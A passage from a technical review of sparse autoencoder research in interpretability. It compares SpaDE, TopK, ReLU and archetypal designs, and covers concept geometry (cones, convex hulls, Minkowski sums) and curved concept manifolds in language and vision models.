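Their appendix points to another cause. Two directions are enough to reconstruct any point in a plane. The tested values of k ran from 4 to 64, and at the larger values TopK represented all the data with two latents. A latent active on all six clusters has an F1 of only about 0.29 on each. TopK could have given each cluster its own latents, but its loss measures only reconstruction, and two shared latents reconstruct the data very well. So an encoder whose shape fits the concepts can isolate them, but training may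 still find a solution that doesn't.

Reconstruction error barely reflected these differences. All four SAEs ended with similar error, except at the densest settings, where TopK used the two shared latents and had clearly lower error.

### Clusters of different dimension

The heterogeneity experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. They varied within nested subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively, and all had about the same total variance. The SAEs had 512 latents, and k ranged over the powers of two from 4 to 256.

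TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The six-dimensional cluster, for example, needed k = 8. No single k suited all five clusters. The other three designs explained 80% of the variance of nearly every cluster across their settings, using more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. At one setting, SpaDE's number of active latents almost equalled each cluster's dimension.

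The exact threshold for TopK is less certain. In a round n-dimensional cluster, k perpendicular directions explain a fraction k/n of the variance, so explaining 80% takes about 5 directions for the smallest cluster and 101 for the largest. Every dimension in the experiment is two less than a power of two, and the first k tested above the 80% figure was always above the full dimension too, so the results can't show which of the two is the threshold. The mismatch is clear, but it comes from fixing k for every input. The comparison did not include BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs.

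### A formal grammar and an image model

In both synthetic experiments, the clusters are concepts by definition, and SpaDE's designers chose the data's two properties. The setup of tests on neural network activations favours SpaDE less, because nobody arranged the concepts in advance.

For the first network, Hindupur's team trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from a simple artificial grammar with English word order. They then trained SAEs with 256 latents on its 128-dimensional activations and treated the parts of speech as concepts. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1 for the parts of speech. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and the sparsity that worked best for them differed between parts of speech. TopK needed different values of k to reconstruct different parts of speech well, as it had with the synthetic clusters. The comparison favored the standard designs, because the team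 tried a range of settings for them and reported the best results, while SpaDE kept the settings that had worked on the synthetic data.

The other network was DINOv2, a pretrained image model. The concepts were the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photo collection, with about 1,500 images each. SpaDE had the most selective latents for every class, and some reached an F1 of 1 for tench (a fish), English springer, French horn and gas pump. Other SpaDE latents responded to hands, fins, church windows or the background. The SAEs had 200 latents for 768-dimensional activations, so their dictionaries were not overcomplete. Researchers usually use overcomplete dictionaries when they apply SAEs to language models, so the result is weak evidence about that setting.

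A low F1 for a ReLU latent is weak evidence that a concept is not linearly separable. Hindupur and colleagues take the uneven ReLU and JumpReLU scores as a sign that some classes are less linearly separable than others. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the same ten classes, using activations from the newer DINOv3. Each classifier separates a class from the rest with one flat boundary, just as a ReLU latent does. The classifiers reached an F1 of about 0.998 on the data they were fitted to, but even the best combinations of ReLU latents reached only 0.752, and the best TopK result was 0.897. Suitable half-spaces therefore existed for DINOv3, but SAE training did not find them. The classifiers had labels and the SAEs did not, and DINOv2 may arrange the classes differently.

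### SpaDE on other concepts and models

Unlike these four experiments, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested concepts that occur together, using sentences each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers trained several kinds of SAE on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, then measured how strongly each label correlated with its best latent.

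Among the unsupervised methods, TopK did well, and SAEs trained on the differences between pairs of activations had the best or nearly best results. SpaDE did not lead, but its scores stayed steady as the team increased the correlation between two concepts in the training data, up to 0.5. Supervised linear probes beat every SAE until the correlation was about 0.9.

SpaDE also reconstructs large language model activations less accurately. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained several designs on activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while most of the standard SAEs explained around 85%, so they excluded SpaDE from their main experiments. Better tuning might narrow the gap. But with about 38% of the variance missing, SpaDE's selective latents may describe only the part of the activations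 that is easiest to divide into clusters.

A test by some of SpaDE's own designers also favoured another design. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) studied OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and tried to detect illegal moves from how far the model's activations shift between one move and the next. With the raw activations, the detector ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also tested eight SAE designs, including SpaDE and a variant based on angles. The best was a gated SAE, which determines whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active, and it raised the figure to about 75%.

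This is limited evidence about concepts, because the task measures changes in the whole code rather than how well single latents isolate concepts. The comparison also mixed SAEs trained by different teams on differently scaled activations. The result still fits Hindupur and colleagues' view that no SAE design is best for every purpose. They present SpaDE as an example of how to build assumptions about concepts into an encoder, not as the best SAE.

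### Isolating a concept with several latents

A ReLU SAE can isolate a near cluster in the plane by combining two latents. For the near cluster at 60 degrees, one latent is active on a half-plane facing 30 degrees, which also includes the distant cluster at 0 degrees. The other is active on a half-plane facing 90 degrees, which also includes the distant cluster at 120 degrees. Each latent alone has an F1 of only about two-thirds, but the near cluster is the only one in both half-planes, so requiring both latents to be active gives an F1 above 0.99.

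Zhang and colleagues turn this observation into a general theory. They define a concept as a set of data points and let a group of latents describe the region where all of them are active. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex shape that contains it. For ReLU SAEs, they prove two conditions, leaving aside points that lie exactly on a boundary:

- One latent can isolate a concept only if the concept's convex hull does not touch the convex hull of all the other data.
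- A finite group of latents can isolate it only if the concept's convex hull contains none of the other data.

Both conditions are also sufficient if the designer can choose the encoder's weights freely. The near clusters fail the condition for one latent but satisfy the one for a group. A ring-shaped concept with another concept in its centre fails both, because an intersection of half-spaces is always convex, and any convex region that contains the ring also contains its centre.

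A dictionary can also describe many more regions with groups of latents than with single latents. 100 latents form 4,950 pairs, although many of the pairs may describe empty or useless regions.

To see what SAEs learn, Zhang and colleagues generated eight separate clusters in a plane and trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on them. For each cluster, they ranked the latents by F1 and combined the best few. The scores below are for an outer cluster, which one half-plane can isolate, and a cluster surrounded by others, which takes several half-planes to isolate.

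| Cluster | SAE | F1 of best latent | F1 of best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven latents) |
| Surrounded | TopK | 0.441 | 0.958 (three latents) |
| Outer | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 (three latents) |

These are the best results from ten random seeds, and single-latent scores varied considerably between seeds. One latent would have been enough to identify the outer cluster, and at other sparsity levels one latent did reach an F1 of 1. In the dictionary shown here, no latent had a well-placed boundary, so three were needed. Needing several latents may therefore reflect either the arrangement of the concepts or an accident of training.

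Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the ten Imagenette classes and on each of the five star ratings for sentences from Yelp reviews. For 13 of these 15 concepts, a group of latents gave the best ReLU result. But for 12 of the 15, a single TopK latent gave the best result from either design.

Competition between latents helps explain why one TopK latent can be enough. Suppose three latents have the scores 1, x + 2 and 2 − x on a line, and k is 2. At x = 0, the scores are 1, 2 and 2, so the first latent is inactive. At x = 2 they are 1, 4 and 0, and at x = −2 they are 1, 0 and 4, so the first latent is active at both points. Its receptive field has a gap in the middle, which no half-space or intersection of half-spaces can have. A single TopK latent can look like a self-contained detector even though its boundaries depend on many other latents.

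A group of latents can detect a concept that was missing from the SAE's training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on all ten Imagenette classes, a single latent detected tench with an F1 of 0.98. The best group still reached 0.80 when they left tench out of the training data. So finding a concept in the latents does not show that the dictionary has a separate entry for it.

### Concept lattices and false hierarchies

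Many latents can cover one concept, and one latent can cover many concepts. Zhang and colleagues organise these relations using formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that classifies objects by the attributes they share. Here the objects are data points, and the attributes are the latents active on them. The method takes two steps:

1. For a concept C, find f(C), the set of latents that are active on every point in C.
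2. For that set of latents, find g(f(C)), the region where all of them are active.

The result is the smallest region containing C that the dictionary can describe by requiring latents to be active. If this region equals C, the dictionary describes the concept exactly. All such regions, ordered by inclusion, form a concept lattice.

The six clusters show how a lattice can mislead. Suppose one latent points at the near cluster at 60 degrees and is therefore also active on the distant clusters at 0 and 120 degrees. Two more latents each isolate one of those distant clusters. Only the first latent is active on the near cluster, so the near cluster's description fits all three clusters. Each distant cluster has two active latents, and its description fits only that cluster. In the lattice, the near cluster looks like a general concept with two special cases, even though the three clusters do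 not overlap. Adding the half-planes facing 30 and 90 degrees would remove this hierarchy.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained SAEs. They used twelve partly overlapping clusters, none of which was a special case of another. On average, an inner cluster's description covered 92–95% of its outer neighbour, while an outer cluster's description covered 70–73% of its inner neighbour. The apparent hierarchy came partly from the shape of the encoder's half-spaces, which extend outwards.

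In this experiment, very sparse codes also distinguished fewer concepts, although such codes are often easier to read one latent at a time. With about two latents active per input, 59% of the concepts in ReLU SAEs and 76% in TopK SAEs had the same description as another concept. With about 64 active, around three-quarters of concepts had a description that contained no other whole concept.

The false hierarchies would also mislead someone trying to label the latents. For each concept, Zhang and colleagues selected the group of latents that matched it best, then asked which concept someone would infer from that group without knowing the answer. The inference was wrong in at least 80% of cases for concepts whose description contained another whole concept, but in less than 5% for concepts that appeared only as special cases.

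The same method gave mixed results on a language model. Zhang and colleagues analysed 36 existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using about 169,000 vocabulary tokens grouped by first letter. For each letter, they took the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of its tokens. That latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most were broader, such as the latent for "b", which was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues interpret these latents as detecting a slightly different concept, a letter near the start of a token.

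## Concepts as directions and concepts as points

SpaDE's codes sum to 1, while ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK codes only have to be non-negative. This difference reflects two models of what a concept is. For ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, a concept is a direction in activation space and an activation contains some amount of it, while for SpaDE a concept is a point and an activation is some distance from it.

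### Cone and hull

Bhalla and colleagues write both models as constraints on one optimisation problem: choose a dictionary D, and a code z for each activation x, to minimise

‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z),

where R is the sparsity penalty, as before.

| | Concepts as directions | Concepts as points |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | Non-negative | Non-negative and summing to 1 |
| Atoms | Length one | Any position |
| Reconstructions | Cone | Convex hull |

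The cone contains every combination of the atoms with non-negative strengths, so it extends from the origin without limit, while the convex hull contains only weighted averages of the atoms. For the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quadrant, and the hull is the line segment between the two atoms. The activation (3, 2) lies in the quadrant, so the direction model reconstructs it exactly. The nearest point on the segment is (1, 0), which gives the point model a squared error of 8. To fit this activation exactly, the point model needs atoms farther from the origin, for example (5, 0) and (0, 5), where the weights 0.6 and 0.4 give (3, 2).

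### Turning a hull into a slice of a cone

Both models use the decoder Dz and differ only in their constraints. Appending a constant coordinate 1 to every activation and every atom turns the atoms into (5, 0, 1) and (0, 5, 1) and the activation into (3, 2, 1). The last coordinate of a reconstruction is then the sum of the weights, so a non-negative code reconstructs (3, 2, 1) exactly only if its weights sum to 1. The same holds for any set of points, so a convex hull is the slice at height 1 of a cone one dimension higher.

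If the appended constant is a large number M instead of 1, the reconstruction error includes the term M²(1 − Σzᵢ)², which pushes the weights of an ordinary non-negative code towards summing to 1. Conversely, a point model can approximate a cone with one atom at the origin and the others far out along the cone's directions. The atom at the origin takes the remaining weight.

Lifting also helps show when a point model's codes are unique. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (2026) proves that, for a fixed set of archetypes (the points that serve as corners), the best code is unique if the archetypes are linearly independent. This requires at least as many dimensions as archetypes. But it is enough for the lifted archetypes to be linearly independent, which allows one more archetype than there are dimensions. In the plane, the three corners of a triangle give unique codes, but the four corners of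 a square do not, because the square's centre is the average of either pair of opposite corners.

### Magnitude, origin and distance

In the direction model, doubling an activation doubles its code, so a strength can represent intensity and has no upper limit. Weights in the point model are proportions, so a weight of 1 means the activation is at the landmark, and doubling the activation may take it outside the hull.

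The origin also plays a different role in each model. A cone has its tip at the origin (or at the decoder's bias), and a code of zero means that no concept is present. A point model has no zero code because its weights must sum to one, and those weights do not change when the origin moves. If we add (5, 5) to every activation and every landmark, an activation halfway between two landmarks stays halfway between them. With the fixed directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no bias, the same shift changes the code (0.5, 0.5) to (5.5, 5.5).

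Distance between atoms is meaningful only in the point model, where nearby landmarks should stand for similar values and the space between them for intermediate ones. Some concepts, such as temperature, seem to work this way. When Bhalla's team moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B step by step between the average activations for successive temperature ranges, the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "warm" changed smoothly. Researchers disagree about whether the days of the week also work this way. They therefore have to test separately for each concept whether distance is meaningful.

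The models also differ in what counts as representing a curve well. If concepts are directions, a few atoms should span the space that contains the curve. If concepts are points, every active landmark should be close to the curve, and every part of the curve should have a landmark nearby. A circle of radius 1 needs 32 evenly spaced landmarks for every point on it to be within 0.1 of a landmark. If the landmarks are dense enough, linking close neighbours recovers the curve's loops and separate pieces.

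Landmark points represent concepts poorly when concepts combine. If an activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, landmarks that fit the data represent combinations, such as "blue square" and "red circle". The point halfway between these two is also halfway between "blue circle" and "red square", so the weights do not separate colour from shape. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if colours and shapes occupy perpendicular subspaces and every shape vector is at least δ long, landmarks that fit the combined data to within ε lie at least δ − ε from every pure colour. The number of combinations also grows quickly; for example, ten properties with three values each need 30 directions but have 59,049 combinations. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use direction-based SAEs to recover separate concepts, and suggest that a point model would need a separate sum constraint for each group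 of atoms.

### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model with this kind of structure, called the Minkowski representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a layer has a long list of archetypes divided into groups called tiles. Only a few tiles are active at once. Each contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, and the activation is the sum of these contributions. For example, the activation for an image patch might combine rabbit from a tile of animals, brown from a tile of colours and fluffy from a tile of textures. The name comes from the Minkowski sum of two shapes, which is the set of all points that result from adding a point of one to a point of the other.

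Both simpler models are special cases of the hypothesis. With a single tile, it reduces to the point model. If every tile has two archetypes, one at the origin and one further along a direction, each tile contributes a variable amount of its direction. This gives the direction model with limited strengths.

The hypothesis draws partly on the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which objects are points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as colour, weight and temperature. Concepts are convex regions of this space, so if two objects belong to a category, everything on a straight line between them does too. Fel's team identifies tiles with Gärdenfors's convex sets and archetypes with his prototypes, the most typical examples of a category. The match works best for prototypes at the edge of a region, because archetypes are corners and a typical example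 in the middle cannot be one.

The other source is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens. The derivation has three steps:

1. An attention head computes a value vector for each token and returns a weighted average of these vectors. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the output lies in the convex hull of the value vectors.
2. A linear map then carries the output back into activation space. It moves the corners of the hull but leaves the weights unchanged.
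3. The block adds up the outputs of its heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of their hulls.

This argument proves that the outputs lie inside the Minkowski sum, but not that they fill it. The paper shows that they fill it if every head can produce any set of weights. A head with 64-dimensional queries, as in the DINOv2 model that Fel's team studied, can do so for at most 65 tokens, but the model processes 261 tokens per image.

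A larger gap is that the hypothesis assumes one fixed list of archetypes for the layer, but the corners of each hull change from image to image because the model computes its value vectors from the current image. Transformer layers also contain nonlinear steps that the derivation leaves out. Attention therefore makes sums of convex shapes plausible but does not explain why their corners would be stable concepts.

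### Evidence from DINOv2

Fel's team looked for signs of this geometry in DINOv2's final layer, first by comparing two kinds of path between pairs of tokens. Straight lines quickly left the region where activations lie. Paths that moved from one neighbouring activation to the next stayed close to it, which is unsurprising because they pass through observed activations. The straight-line result counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex and so contains every straight line between its points. The result is still compatible with the hypothesis if the data cover the region thinly, or if tokens use different sets of tiles, so that the activations fill several convex pieces.

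Another test used archetypal analysis, a 1994 method that represents data as weighted averages of archetypes, which are weighted averages of data points. With ten archetypes per image, it reconstructed tokens as accurately as an SAE. But it used new archetypes for each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. The result shows that the tokens of one image vary in few dimensions, which would also be true under many other geometries. The test also covers only the single-tile case, so it provides no evidence that activations are sums over tiles.

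Finally, the archetypes formed groups that tended to be active together, as tiles would. Fel's team calls all this evidence preliminary and the hypothesis a refinement of the linear representation hypothesis.

The hypothesis also predicts that steering an activation towards an archetype will strengthen the concept until the activation reaches the archetype, and that pushing further in the same direction will take it out of the valid region. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering with SAE atoms often stops helping, or backfires, at high strengths. A model of concepts as directions with limited strengths predicts much the same, so this pattern alone would not favour archetypes.

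### One hexagon, two inventories

Even if the hypothesis is true, the shape of the activations may not reveal the tiles. Let p and q be unit vectors 60 degrees apart, and let r = q − p, which also has length one. The points p, q, r, −p, −q and −r are the corners of a regular hexagon, and at least two quite different sets of parts produce it:

- Three segments, running from −p/2 to p/2, from −q/2 to q/2 and from −r/2 to r/2.
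- Two opposite triangles, one with corners 0, p and q, the other with corners 0, −p and −q.

We can check this by adding one end from each segment, which gives eight possible sums: the hexagon's six corners, and its centre twice. Adding a corner of one triangle to a corner of the other gives nine sums: the same six corners, and the centre three times. The convex hull of the sums is the same hexagon in both cases.

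If the region is built from segments, the network has three concepts, each a scale with two ends, whereas if it is built from triangles, the network has two concepts, each a mixture of three archetypes. The activation q means "all three scales at their positive ends" in the segment description and "q from one triangle, 0 from the other" in the triangle description. Even a perfect map of the region would not show which description is right.

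How often activations fall at each point might distinguish segments from triangles, given further assumptions. If every part is always at one of its ends or corners, chosen independently and with equal probability, 25% of activations fall at the centre when the parts are segments and 33% when they are triangles. But a network's concepts need not be independent or equally common.

Fel and colleagues prove that Minkowski sums do not, in general, have a unique decomposition. Their example is a rectangle, the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment. Cutting the horizontal segment into two shorter ones gives a new decomposition, and there are infinitely many places to cut. These cuts don't change the directions of the parts, so the hexagon is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to list concepts. Some shapes are less ambiguous. A triangle, for example, decomposes only into smaller copies of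 itself.

Fel's team concludes that recovering the parts from one layer's activations requires strong assumptions. They propose also using attention weights and activations from earlier layers, where the parts may still be separate. In the hexagon example, if one head's outputs filled one triangle and another head's outputs filled the other, recording each head separately would show that the hexagon was made from those two triangles. The team does not carry out this recovery or claim that each head corresponds to one concept.

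### Archetypal SAEs

The dictionary used in *Into the Rabbit Hull* follows a design from *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) that combines points and directions. Every atom must be a weighted average of real activations, but the codes need only be non-negative. The atoms therefore lie in the convex hull of the data, and the reconstructions lie in the cone that the data generate. The design is meant to stop atoms from pointing in directions that the network never uses, and to make separate training runs produce similar dictionaries.

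Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so the team first summarises them with 32,000 k-means cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance outside the hull of these centres.

Stability here is the average cosine similarity between the atoms from two runs, after pairing them as well as possible. On DINOv2, a standard TopK SAE scored 0.54 and the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.93, and both explained about 89% of the variance.

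In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute this stability to how the dictionaries are initialized. Every archetypal run starts with the same cluster centres as its atoms, whereas the standard SAEs start from different random dictionaries. To separate the effect of initialization from that of the archetypal method, they also initialized a standard TopK SAE with the cluster centres. The distances below are one minus the average cosine similarity of the paired atoms, so lower values mean closer agreement.

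| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 76% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91% |

With the same start, the standard SAE was more stable and reconstructed better than the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs different random starts. After 50 million tokens, the distance between two runs, measured from each atom to its nearest counterpart, had fallen to about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for standard SAEs. The archetypal constraint seemed to slow convergence.

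Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the similarity measure. If activations have a large average, all the cluster centres point partly in its direction, so even unrelated atoms look alike. The DINOv2 centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with one another. Subtracting the average activation reduced this to about zero. The *Archetypal SAE* paper reports standardising its data, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

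Their experiments cover one class of images and one layer of a small language model, with no search over settings, so the constraint may help elsewhere. Still, they undermine the original comparison as evidence that the constraint makes SAEs converge. The theory in *Archetypal SAE* does not provide that evidence either. Its stability theorem limits how far apart two dictionaries can be, but the limit is so loose that two very different dictionaries can easily satisfy it. Even for identical data, it is about twice the overall size of the data matrix multiplied by the square root of the number of atoms.

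Fel and colleagues report other advantages that do not depend on agreement between runs. In one test, they made collages of four objects drawn from a known set of 20 and checked whether single latents could detect each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for TopK, which is only one point better than a detector that always answers "absent". This comparison also doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the constraint or from starting at cluster centres.

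### Concept cones

Researchers can also use direction models to compare SAEs with supervised methods. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as a bird's wing colour, and then classifies the input from those predictions alone. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) observe that such a model, like an SAE, learns a list of directions and gives each a non-negative score. They call the set of non-negative combinations of the directions a concept cone. On this account, supervised models and SAEs differ in how they choose a cone, and an SAE can recover a supervised concept if the concept's direction lies in the SAE's cone.

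To test this, the team tried to rebuild each supervised direction from a few SAE atoms with non-negative strengths. Coverage is the share of the directions' squared length that the atoms reproduce. For DINOv2 activations on ImageNet, coverage was only 0.01 for a trained TopK SAE, compared with 0.87 for an untrained one with random atoms. Yet the trained SAE's codes explained 77% of the variance in the supervised scores, while the random SAE's codes explained 27%.

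Random atoms do well on coverage because a cone can easily be large enough to contain every vector, which makes high coverage uninformative. In the plane, nonnegative combinations of three directions 120 degrees apart produce every vector, and in d dimensions d + 1 directions can be enough. A classical result in probability shows that 2d random directions generate the whole space half of the time, and the SAEs in this experiment had twice as many atoms as dimensions by default. Rocchi and colleagues therefore combine coverage with measures of how closely directions and activation patterns match. No SAE design did best on every measure. On bird photographs, for example, standard ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had higher coverage than archetypal SAEs, but archetypal SAEs agreed better with the supervised model about which concepts were most active in an image.

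Low coverage also doesn't necessarily mean that an SAE has missed a concept. A supervised direction is a probe, which is used to read a concept from an activation, while an SAE atom is used to write the concept into one. In the earlier example, the atoms for "cat" and "happy" were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the probe for "cat" was (1, −0.75). Every vector in the cone of the two atoms has a non-negative second coordinate, so the probe lies outside the cone. The closest vector in the cone is (1, 0), which has only 64% of the probe's squared length. An SAE that had learned both atoms perfectly would therefore have a coverage of at most 0.64 for "cat".

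## How a dictionary of directions represents a curved concept

A direction represents a concept with a single number, its strength. This suits a concept that is only more or less present, such as "is French text". Concepts such as temperature, date or position in a line of text also have a value, and the activations for different values often lie along a curve or a surface. An SAE can still reconstruct these activations, because a sum of atoms can reach any point on a curve. But it can do this in many ways, most of which spread one concept over latents that mean little on their own.

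### Curves in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* used SAEs to find the circles of weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. They sought irreducible features, which no rotation can split into two independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible if they vary independently, but the two coordinates of a circle depend on each other. Of 1,000 groups of atoms from GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century all scored in the top 30 for irreducibility. Activation intensity also varied, which changes the circle's radius, so the shape is closer to a cone.

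Other curves span more dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95% of their variance. A linear probe also predicts the count well (R² = 0.985), so a good linear readout does not show that the values lie on a straight line.

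Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest why a network might bend a curve like this. Along a straight line, a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily, so it can't single out temperatures that are warm but not hot. When a curve bends through more dimensions, later layers can linearly read more functions of the value it represents.

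Bhalla and colleagues found that different concepts form different shapes in the activations of layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They filled sentence templates with different values, such as temperatures or ages, and applied principal component analysis to the activations of the last token. Temperatures and ages form lines, days a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it. Geographical coordinates form a branching tree. A template keeps the rest of the sentence fixed, so the concept accounts for most of the variation. In ordinary text, other concepts would contribute to the same activations and could hide the shape.

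### Distance along a manifold

Researchers call these curves and surfaces manifolds. Modell and colleagues explain how distance along a manifold could match distance between the values of a concept. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance d between any two, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that the network gives each value z its own unit vector φ(z), which changes continuously with z. For values close together, they also assume that the cosine similarity of the vectors depends only on the distance:

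φ(z)·φ(z′) = g(d²),

where g decreases as d grows from zero. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so here it is 2 − 2g(d²). Since g(0) = 1, this is about −2g′(0)d² when d is small. A small step of size d between values is therefore a step of about √(−2g′(0)) times d in activation space. Adding up such steps shows that the length of any path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path through the values. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points on the manifold need not match anything.

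To test this, Modell's team linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest paths along the links. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these path lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 did not fit at first, because recent years lie further apart than early ones. Measuring distance on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is GPT-2's release year, gave a correlation of 0.99. The researchers chose that scale after seeing the mismatch, so this fit is weaker evidence than the one for dates. Colours matched a circle of hues only weakly.

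### Seven days or a ring

Points arranged around a circle do not show that the network represents anything between them. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B places "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as though position on the circle encoded time. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small and not specific to time. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

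When a prompt split the model's confidence between two days, the activations mostly moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it from one day to the other, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps either. In web text, the words before a weekday shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta's team subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

If so, a dictionary with one atom per day would suit the weekdays well, and a latent's strength could fall as the day becomes less clear from the text. This may not hold for other circles. Gupta and colleagues note that a concept with only seven possible values is especially likely to look discrete, and they have not yet tested continuous concepts such as colour.

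### Sums of manifolds

To say what an SAE should recover, Bhalla and colleagues extend the linear representation hypothesis to an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = the sum of fᵢ(mᵢ) over a few active concepts i.

Here mᵢ, a point on the manifold of concept i, represents the concept's current value, and fᵢ maps that point into activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, each term is a non-negative strength times a fixed direction, zᵢaᵢ, and the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. On other manifolds, a term can change direction as well as length, as it does when a day-of-the-week concept changes from Tuesday to Friday. The researchers use the model to define success for an SAE and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

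The number of atoms needed to represent a manifold depends on how many dimensions the manifold spans, which can exceed its own dimension. A circle is one-dimensional, since a single coordinate locates any point on it, but it spans a plane. The character-count curve is also one-dimensional but spans about six dimensions.

### One circle, many dictionaries

Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and a dictionary has n atoms of length one, evenly spaced around it. If only one atom can be active, the best choice is the nearest. For a point at an angle t from that atom, the best strength is cos t, which leaves a squared error of sin² t. Averaging over the arc nearest to each atom, from −π/n to π/n, gives

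mean squared error = ½ − n·sin(2π/n)/(4π).

The error is about 0.18 for four atoms and 0.05 for eight. When there are already many atoms, doubling their number divides the error by about four.

If two atoms can be active, the reconstruction error is zero. Every point on the circle lies between two neighbouring atoms, and with three or more atoms these neighbours are less than 180 degrees apart, so some non-negative combination of them equals that point. Three atoms therefore reconstruct the circle as well as three hundred. Rotating all the atoms together also leaves the error at zero, so reconstruction error doesn't determine how many atoms there are or where they lie.

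An SAE's sum penalty depends on the number of atoms. When a point lies between two atoms, their strengths add up to more than 1 because the atoms partly cancel. With n atoms, the sum averages tan(π/n)/(π/n) around the circle.

| Atoms | Error, one active | Error, two active | Average sum of strengths, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
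| 16 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.01 |

Extra atoms thus keep lowering the penalty, though the gains soon become tiny. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle. The larger SAEs divided the circle more finely, and the loss fell slightly with each increase in size.

The penalty still doesn't favor one rotation of the atoms over another, but unevenly distributed data can. If the activations formed seven tight clusters around the circle, seven atoms pointing at the clusters would reconstruct each activation almost exactly with one active latent, and rotating those atoms would make the fit worse.

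### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold that spans k dimensions.

| | Atoms used for the manifold | Atoms active at each point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About k | The whole group |
| Shattering | Many more than k | One or a few, different in each region |
| Dilution | Many more than k | Several, in overlapping sets |

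Eight atoms with one active at a time would shatter a circle, and 24 atoms with five or six active at each point would dilute it. Both are forms of tiling. Capture is the easiest to interpret because the same few latents are active all along the manifold and their strengths serve as coordinates. Formally, an SAE captures a manifold at precision ε if one fixed group of at most k atoms reconstructs every point to within ε.

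A subspace-recovery theorem gives sufficient conditions for capture:

- Some group of k atoms spans exactly the subspace that contains the manifold.
- The dictionary is incoherent: the cosine similarity of any two atoms, ignoring its sign, is at most μ, and μ < 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

An idealised sparse encoder that uses this dictionary then captures the manifold, with an error at most proportional to λ. Without incoherence, the encoder could use atoms outside the group in place of those inside it. For k = 2, incoherence requires every pair of atoms to be more than 70 degrees apart, treating opposite directions as the same, and for k = 6 the required angle is almost 85 degrees.

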